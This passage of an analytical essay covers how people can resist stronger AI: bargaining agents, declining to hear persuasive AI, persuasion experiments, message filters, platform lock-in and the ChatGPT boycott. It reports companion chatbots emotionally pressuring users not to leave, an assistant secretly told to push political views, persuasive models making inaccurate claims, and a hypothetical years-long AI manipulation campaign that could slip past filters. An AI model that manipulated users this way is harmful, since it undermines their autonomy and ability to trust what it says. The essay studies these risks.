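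Even capable agents don't yet make full use of what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Opening offers influenced the result more than the two sides' actual preferences did. The large gaps between models therefore seem to come from fairly simple differences, such as how much an agent first asks for and how soon it gives in.

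### Sending one's own AI

If the other side has a better bargainer, a person can hire one too instead of walking away. In the translator's case, an agent as good as the publisher's would raise the translator's bargaining weight from 0.2 to 0.5. A translator with no other income would then get $50 a day instead of $20, before paying for the agent.

| Translator's alternative | Share when bargaining alone | Share with an equal agent | Gain |
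|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| $30 a day during the talks | $44 | $65 | $21 |
| $30 a day only by leaving | $30 | $50 | $20 |

An equally capable agent is worth most to someone with no alternative to the deal. In this example, it is also worth more than the rival publisher's offer. People who need the deal and have few alternatives may therefore gain more from better representation than from being able to leave.

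But an equally capable agent may be hard to get. Zhu and colleagues describe a likely mismatch in which shoppers use small models that run on their phones and large merchants use powerful models in data centers. Subscribing to a leading general model might not close the gap. The small model trained specifically to bargain as a buyer, described earlier, kept nearly twice as much of the surplus as GPT-5.4. Companies can afford such training more easily than shoppers can because they negotiate so often. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

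Suppose a car dealer spends $200,000 on a specialized agent and uses it for 100,000 sales, which works out to $2 per sale. If the agent gets 2% more from each buyer, as the strong sellers did against weak buyers in Zhu and colleagues' tests, it brings in an extra $600 on a $30,000 car. A buyer could sensibly pay up to $600 for an agent that prevented this loss, but not $200,000. A subscription service or a consumer organization could spread the cost over many buyers. In Project Deal, 46% of the people Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

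People might not be able to tell which negotiating agent to pay for. Participants with the weaker model barely noticed the difference, so a company could sell a poor negotiator to satisfied customers for years. The problem resembles Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Independent tests could help, as a mechanic's inspection does with cars, but they would have to measure bargaining skill rather than general ability.

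Good instructions may help as well. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzes a competition in which people repeatedly refined their agents' instructions, and the agents then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the agents did. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what sellers had asked for. A brief request in an interview may be too crude to matter much, so careful instructions could become another advantage for those with the time to write and test them.

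Liang and Xu point out that the patience written into an agent's instructions doesn't have to match its owner's. Someone in a hurry could tell an agent to act as if it could wait. The setting is easy to change, but the best choice varied with the role and the model. In the experiment, each agent also learned the other's patience from the instructions. Outside the experiment, an opponent would have no reason to believe a buyer who claimed unlimited patience but needed a car by Monday.

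An agent may also waste a good outside option. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes negotiations over a house in which each side had a strong or weak position. One weak buyer had young children, lived in an apartment and had no other house to consider. In one set of tests, some models, including GPT-4o-mini, settled at around $225,000 whichever side had the stronger position. A buyer who sent such an agent would have gained nothing from having several other houses to choose from.

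The decision to leave is the easiest part of a negotiation to protect. Before the talks start, a person can work out the worst terms that would still beat the alternative, and a simple program can then reject anything worse, however persuasive the other side is. Liang and Xu recommend such an automatic check for weaker models. The check needs a realistic estimate of what the deal is worth, and most of the buyers who lost money in their study got that estimate wrong. The limit also has to stay secret, because a seller that learns a buyer's maximum can ask for exactly that. A translator who sets a minimum of $30 can't end up with less by sending a weak agent, but may get only $30.

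## Refusing to listen to a persuasive AI

A price limit set before a negotiation works because a program can enforce it regardless of what the other side says. Someone deciding whether a medicine is safe or how to vote has no such limit to apply, and a persuasive AI may have information they need. Refusing to listen can therefore do more harm than declining a bet at chess, and a perfectly rational listener would normally gain nothing by it.

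### Why a rational listener always listens

A rational person can't expect to lose by listening to a message, because they can still do what they had planned and will change their plans only if the message gives them reason to expect more from a different choice. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

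Write *P*(*m*) for the chance of hearing message *m*, and *V*(*a*, *m*) for the average payoff from action *a* after hearing it. Good's theorem is that

∑ *P*(*m*) × max *V*(*a*, *m*) ≥ max ∑ *P*(*m*) × *V*(*a*, *m*)

where the sums cover all possible messages and "max" means choosing the best action. On the left, the listener chooses after each message. On the right, they choose once, before hearing anything. The left side can't be smaller, because a listener is free to choose the same action after every message.

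Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse. Suppose the bet is equally likely to win or lose $1, so it is worth nothing on average, and a tipster offers a free forecast. The tipster predicts a win half the time. The horse wins 70% of the time after that prediction and 30% of the time otherwise. Someone who bets only after a favorable forecast gains an average of 40 cents per bet and bets half the time, so the forecast is worth 20 cents. Random forecasts are worth nothing but do no harm. Even a forecast from a tipster who is wrong 70% of the time is worth 20 cents to someone who knows this and bets only after unfavorable forecasts.

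The theorem assumes that listening is free, that it doesn't affect the events in question, and that the listener updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Listening to an AI is rarely free, since it can write faster than anyone can read. Other people may also react to what someone has learned, as in the example of the restaurant owner's filter against blackmail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this among several exceptions.

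Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which free evidence predictably misleads. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a person who glances at it can tell where it points only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the person can tell that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance makes "even" look likely when the truth is "odd". The reverse happens when the number is even. Someone who could pay 60 cents for a bet on either side that returns $1 would always pick the losing side after looking, so they would do better not to look. The example assumes that people can fail to know exactly what evidence they have received, and Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this.

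### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an example to show how much a persuader can gain from a listener who makes no mistakes. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly.

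With no evidence, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about 70 of them. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions by choosing a less precise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge in this model to convict.

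The judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent, and correctly acquits 40. That makes 70 correct decisions, the same number the judge would make with no evidence. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, but wouldn't do any better by ignoring its results.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would win the prosecutor more convictions. If the judge started from the same facts and reasoned correctly, even a superhuman persuader could not get more than 60 defendants convicted.

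A judge who simply trusts the prosecutor has no such protection. If the prosecutor no longer has to be honest and accuses everyone, the judge convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty.

| What the prosecutor does | What the judge does | Convictions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents nothing | Acquits everyone | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | Follows the evidence | 30 | 100 |
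| Designs the evidence but reports it honestly | Follows the evidence | 60 | 70 |
| Accuses everyone | Believes every accusation | 100 | 30 |

The trusting judge would make more correct decisions by ignoring the prosecutor. More generally, if the prosecutor accuses all the guilty and a share *q* of the innocent, a trusting judge makes 100 − 70*q* correct decisions. Trusting the prosecutor is better than ignoring him only if *q* is below three-sevenths, or about 43%. A judge who doesn't know *q* can't tell which policy is better, and people are often in this position with an AI whose instructions they haven't seen.

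Partial refusal can work better than either policy. Suppose the judge refuses to convict anyone who is less than 90% likely to be guilty, and the prosecutor knows this rule and has to report honestly. The prosecutor's best option is then an investigation that implicates only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants, so the judge is right about 97 times out of 100. As with a policy of refusing blackmail, this works only if the other side learns about the rule in advance and believes it.

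### Refusing arguments one cannot check

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recommends a similar policy for arguments. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, once read a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that his own judgment was useless in ancient history, and now sides with the professors. If someone presents a brilliant argument for an alternative, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

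By Bayes' rule, the better an AI gets at defending falsehoods, the less its arguments should count. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true. If a speaker can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a convincing case raises the chance to about 31%. If an AI can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones, the chance stays at 10%.

This reasoning assumes that the AI will argue for anything. An equally persuasive AI that argued only for claims it had good reason to believe would be worth hearing. A listener who can't assess the arguments therefore has to assess the source by asking who runs the AI and what they want.

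The drawback is that the policy rejects true arguments along with false ones. A patient who follows it will ignore a quack selling a miracle cure, but also a correct argument that their doctor has missed something. Whether following the policy is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If believing a false argument does ten times as much harm as believing a true one does good, a person who can't tell them apart should refuse them all unless more than about 91% are true.

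The policy also protects whatever people already believe. Alexander notes that people in some circles would find it strange enough to reject if someone told them astrology doesn't work. He is glad that some people never adopt the policy, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He uses it mainly in fields he knows little about that are full of deceptive arguments, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning.

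### How far AI moves the people who listen

The policy requires people to hear a good argument and not be persuaded by it. Experiments suggest that many people can't do this, at least when an AI makes the argument in a text conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the AI moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

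The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. But as the AI became more persuasive, it tended to become less accurate. The most persuasive versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be why it succeeded, since telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

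*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Among listeners who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

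Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests a partial form of withdrawal, in which someone still listens to an AI but could insist on short replies at a human pace. In the experiment, these limits reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points.

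Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Warning people about a persuasive AI doesn't reliably protect them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer people toward sponsored products. With no label or warning, about 61% chose one. When the experimenters labeled the sponsored products and told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still did, a drop that could be due to chance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing about immigration was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. People who expect to discount what an AI tells them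 may therefore be overconfident, and declining the conversation is a safer defense than staying on guard during it.

The effects do fade, although at very different rates in different studies.

| Study | Effect right after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 100% (for comparison) | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks |
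| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A person who has already had the conversation can therefore still protect themselves by waiting before they act. Waiting matters because AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. In a comparison with human experts, people who had just talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else, while professional fundraisers raised donations by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the first donations had already been made.

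### Do people choose to hear the AI out?

All these studies paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to test whether people would talk to a persuasive chatbot by choice. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second advertisement offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 (about 1 in 80) wrote something, and 73 wrote at least twice.

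Most of those people were probably just ignoring an advertisement, as they would any other, and not making a decision about AI, but the effect is the same. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but a campaign would struggle to find enough people willing to talk to it.

People now bring their own questions to chatbots, so a persuader may not need to advertise. Politics is a small part of what they ask about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Around 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 included a request for a recommendation on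 how to vote. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so there are still many political conversations, although people who raise politics tend to have opinions that are hard to change.

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could end a conversation with the AI after two exchanges and still receive full payment, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges, or about nine minutes. Few people accept an invitation to be persuaded, and those who do tend to stay, so refusing to start probably protects more people than being free to leave partway through.

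### Covert persuasion

People can't refuse to listen to persuasion they don't recognize, such as persuasion hidden in help with a budget. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed because the remarks were out of place, but they might not notice a subtler chatbot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested AI persuasion on 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built AI assistant. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

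The covert campaign had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. If opinions were counted as votes on whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The covert campaign was weak partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the experimenters added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people whose habits gave the assistant more chances heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation.

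When the chatbot that promoted products was told to hide its intent, it also became less persuasive, and 40.7% of people chose a sponsored product, compared with about 61% when it could persuade freely. A persuader apparently has to give up some effectiveness to be harder to notice.

People with the covert version were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but the experimenters were paying them for at least ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence of whether ordinary customers would leave.

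A company could go further than these experimenters did by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, or by pushing several related opinions at once. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. Individual users would have trouble detecting such persuasion because each sees only their own conversations. Outside auditors have a better chance because they can send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers have started to lean one way.

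### Letting another AI read the messages first

An AI could also refuse to listen on a person's behalf. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, debated this idea online after Christiano published a story about how AI might go wrong. In the story, people were still reasonably safe from AI-powered persuasion. Dai asked how they could avoid such persuasion without listening only to trusted people and AIs, which would deprive them of much that is true and useful.

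Christiano's first answer was that attention would be scarce. People would receive far more messages than they could read, so they would ignore strangers, and an attacker usually can't force anyone to read something. Senders would also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Suppose a sender forfeits $50 if the recipient later finds that a message was manipulative, and recipients discover manipulation 10% of the time. The average penalty for a manipulative message is then $5, so manipulation that earns the sender less than $5 is unprofitable. An honest sender who is wrongly accused once in 1,000 messages loses an average of 5 cents per message.

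Finally, automated systems would read most messages first and warn the recipient about their intended effect. Christiano argued that recognizing manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable AI working for the recipient can predict this too, and either block the message or explain the error. The recipient would need an AI about as good as the attacker's, which is the same difficulty shoppers face when negotiating with large merchants.

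Dai replied by describing an attack that such a filter might miss. Someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, and to maximize the chance that he adopts a certain moral theory and spreads it. Every message looks like part of a normal conversation about ethics. Nobody has a reliable test for errors in moral philosophy, so a filter can't check these messages as reliably as it can check a claim about vaccines.

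Christiano considered a simple version where the attacker's AI drafts several natural replies and sends whichever one pushes hardest toward the theory. Hackenburg and colleagues have since done something close to this with political arguments. They had models write at least 12 replies at a time and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9.

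Christiano thought a filter would eventually detect that the replies leaned suspiciously in one direction. If a neutral person's remarks favored the theory half of the time, ten favorable remarks in a row would happen in about one in 1,000 conversations. An attacker who drafted four such remarks each time and sent the most favorable one would get ten in a row in about half of conversations. But a sincere believer in the theory would also make ten favorable remarks in a row, and Dai doesn't want the filter to block sincere believers. Christiano conceded that the filter can't see the drafts the attacker discarded. He thought this would matter only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew but the recipient and their AI didn't.

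The experiments partly support Christiano on factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, so a filter could catch many of the errors that listeners miss. But in the comparison with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A filter that removed every falsehood would still let through a one-sided selection of true facts like the honest prosecutor's.

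Dai worried more about what filters would do to honest people. Suppose Dai's views changed for good reasons, but in a direction that Christiano's AI hadn't predicted. Dai's AI might warn him that sharing his new view would make Christiano's AI suspect he had been manipulated, and might get him blocked. People would learn to say what the filters would accept, and the filters would end up steering what humanity could come to believe about right and wrong. If the filters were badly designed, people might be unable to fix them together, because a sincere proposal to change a filter would look the same as an attack on it.

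Christiano said he had a different design in mind, in which filters would judge the effects of a message and not whether its sender was behaving normally. He also suggested that people postpone hard moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development is over, and tell their AIs in the meantime not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. His main concern was whether people would do this or just keep arguing on the internet. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, although it didn't seem especially hard in principle, and he compared it to computer security.

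Dai's objection is the stronger one for moral and political questions, where there is no agreed standard for what counts as an error. Christiano's approach looks more promising for scams, sales pitches and factual claims, where the recipient can later find out whether a message harmed them and claim the deposit.

Even there, some people would be better protected than others. Christiano expected that the people who were easiest to manipulate would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future for a while, and that many would return later, for example through governments that still cared about their welfare. Until then, the people with the weakest defenses would have little say in how the filters worked.

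## Leaving a platform that others stay on

Someone who quits a social network or a messaging app loses touch with the people who stay, while someone who refuses to talk to a persuasive chatbot loses only what it would have told them. A parent may want to leave an app that the rest of a school class uses, for example. This difficulty comes from a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects can keep people on a service that harms them, even if all of them would be better off somewhere else.

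### Why nobody goes first

Suppose the class's app is worth 10 points to each parent when everyone is on it, and proportionally less as people leave. It also does each user 4 points of harm, for example by showing them posts that keep them up at night. A rival app is harmless, but nobody uses it yet. If *m* is the share of parents who have moved, the two apps are worth:

- Old app: 10(1 − *m*) − 4
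- Rival: 10*m*

| Share who have moved | Value of staying | Value of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | 6 |
| 100% | −4 | 10 |

The first parent to move to the rival platform gives up 6 points and gets nothing, so nobody leaves alone, although everyone would gain 4 points if the whole class moved. Once more than 30% have moved, the rival is the better choice, and each new arrival makes it better still, so the rest follow.

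A more harmful app has a lower tipping point. If the harm is *h* points, the rival becomes the better choice when *m* passes ½ − *h*/20. This tipping point is 40% for a harm of 2 and 10% for a harm of 8. But a parent would leave before anyone else did only if the harm were above 10, so the app could get more than twice as bad before it lost its first user.

Because people differ, those who use an app least or suffer most from it can leave first. Whether others follow depends on how many of their own contacts have left. In a class of 25, eight parents leaving could be enough to get the others to follow, even if the rest of the country stayed on the old app.

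The class could protect the first movers with a pledge that takes effect only when 60% of parents have signed. Everyone who signed would then get at least 6 points from the rival, as much as they got before, even if nobody else followed. Parents could also use both apps for a while, but they would have to check two sets of messages and put up with the harm in the meantime. Rules requiring the apps to exchange messages would reduce that burden.

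An experiment on TikTok fits this account. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared how people would replace TikTok if they alone left with how they would replace it if an American ban removed everyone at once. People valued other social apps substantially more when everybody was leaving.

### Students who would pay to remove an app

In the example, a parent on neither app gets zero however many others use the old one, but social networks can also hurt people who don't use them. On a campus where everyone is on Instagram, a student without it may miss invitations that would have reached them another way if Instagram didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls a product a trap when people feel pressure to use it because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist.

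They tested this idea on more than 1,000 American college students, using TikTok and Instagram, where algorithms choose much of what people see. Each student first named the payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The students knew that the experimenters would later pick a random offer and pay it only if it met the student's price. Naming a false price can't help under these rules. For example, a student who would accept $50 but asks for $70 misses an offer of $60.

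The students then named a price for leaving if the experimenters also asked all the other participants at their university to leave. Finally, the students said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
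| Payment users wanted when others were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with nonusers included | $43 | $9 |

The figures also give a rough estimate of the cost of being left out. The average TikTok user would be $24 better off on a campus without TikTok and $55 worse off if they left and everyone else stayed, so they would be $79 worse off leaving alone than if nobody had the app. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

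People without an account were especially keen to see the apps go: 83% would pay to remove TikTok from campus and 56% would pay to remove Instagram. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on an app they wished would disappear, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus, so most would not have paid to remove it. For TikTok, the share of users who count as trapped depends on the question. By the payment measure, 60% would be better off without the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A student might like a month's break from the app and still not want it to disappear for good.

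The mass departure was also less certain than the individual one, because it required the experimenters to recruit two-thirds of a university's students. An earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that participants put the chance of reaching that share at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's presence even less, so participants' doubt probably led the study to underestimate the size of the trap.

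Students might also pay to remove TikTok because they dislike the company or disapprove of how others spend their time. To check this, the experimenters asked the same questions about map apps, which the students wanted to keep. So a general dislike of phone apps is an unlikely explanation, but a dislike of TikTok in particular is still possible. Older people or children may also pay quite different amounts.

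Despite these doubts, the results show why heavy use is poor evidence that a service is good for its users. Someone looking only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok made the students much better off.

A company can strengthen this kind of trap by making it more unpleasant to be off its platform. The 2023 paper gives the example of Apple's messaging service, which shows texts from other companies' phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. Some iPhone owners look down on people whose texts appear in green.

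### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. People can use one without their friends being on it, so network effects do little to keep them there. But the apps make more money from advertising, subscriptions and extra purchases the more time people spend talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what the chatbots do when a user tries to go.

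GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of the pressuring replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about one in eight described holding the user back or refusing them permission to go. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

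To measure how a chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar goodbye on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

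| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
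| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |

Curiosity explained much of why people responded to the promise of one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after every kind of pressure. Enjoyment was not what kept them there. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a pressuring reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening just after Jessie had "grabbed" them.

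Needy and threatening replies made people more inclined to quit the app, but promising one more thing did not, even though it kept them there the longest. A company could therefore drop the lines that annoy people and keep the most effective one, with little risk of losing customers over it. But people's intentions after reading a single message are weak evidence of what they would do, especially after months of such messages.

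The delays were also short, averaging 82 seconds for the most effective reply, which worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Even 15 minutes is too short to form much of a bond with a chatbot, and established users can be far more attached. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions similar to grief, which suggests that for some of them, quitting would feel like losing a relationship.

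Users can avoid the pressure simply by closing the app without saying goodbye. Most people already do. Only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained a farewell. But people said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the heaviest users give a chatbot the most chances to pressure them to stay.

Heavy users of AI in general also seem to find it hardest to give up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) found that how often people used generative AI best predicted how much they would need to be paid to go without it. Using AI at work was the second-best predictor, so much of this attachment may be practical rather than emotional. A writer who needs a chatbot to meet deadlines may find it as hard to leave as someone who considers it a friend.

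### The boycott of ChatGPT

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on a classified network. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026), OpenAI replaced Anthropic, which had refused a similar arrangement, in a deal worth up to $200 million. Users called for a boycott under the name QuitGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) mentions a Reddit post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" that drew 30,000 upvotes.

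US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The typical daily change is 9%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

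These percentages don't show how many people left, and a person who deletes the app can still use the website. Later figures suggest that people did leave, but few compared with ChatGPT's total users. In April, people deleted the app 132% more often than a year earlier, but monthly users had also grown by 78%, according to Bonifield (2026). If the two figures cover the same people, deletions per user rose by about 30%. User growth had slowed from 168% in January, but ChatGPT was still gaining users.

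ChatGPT regained the top place in Apple's app store in March, but that ranking measures new downloads, so it doesn't show that the people who left came back. The closest public evidence on whether they did is the share of visits that each chatbot sends to other websites. Claude's share more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April (TechRadar, 2026), so it lost less than a fifth of what it had gained. Most of the new users may have stayed, but a few people who click on many links can affect this figure as much as many people who rarely click.

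The boycott's effect is also hard to separate from a decline that had already started. ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot users in the United States fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%, according to figures from the app research firm Apptopia in 9to5Mac (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", Futurism reports. The financial damage was probably slight. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* assumes a loss of 10 million people, or about 1% of ChatGPT's users, which it treats as an overestimate. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

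OpenAI did miss several monthly sales targets that year, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links this to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

### Leaving a company without leaving AI

Many of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend probably went to Claude. Switching was enough for anyone protesting a military contract, but it would do little for someone who wanted to avoid persuasive chatbots or felt they were forgetting how to write without help, because another company's chatbot poses much the same problem.

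Switching AI companies is fairly easy because chatbots depend much less on network effects than social networks do. Claude can answer a tax question just as well if all the user's friends are on ChatGPT. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI companies keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Customers switch more often when a company releases a major new model, and they care much less about using any one company than about having AI at all.

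But a customer who cancels a subscription hasn't necessarily joined a rival. Some continue with the free version, and others stop using AI, at least for a time. According to Blacker (2026), half of casual users stop in any given month, and about a quarter of those who have stopped return in the next. If everyone who had stopped were equally likely to return, 58% would be back within three months. Most people also have no second chatbot ready, as Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% use only one.

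Leaving a chatbot may become harder as companies connect it to their other services. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes how Google has begun linking Gemini to people's email, photos and search history. Someone who moved to a rival would lose an assistant that already had access to details such as their flight times, unless they could transfer that information. Google has also built Gemini into its search engine and the Chrome browser, so deleting the Gemini app doesn't remove it from either.

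For now, dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor. Egan and colleagues expect this competition to keep limiting what the companies can charge, unless one of them builds a better model than the others can match. That company's customers could still leave, but they would have to accept a worse model.

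## When the threat to leave restrains a stronger AI

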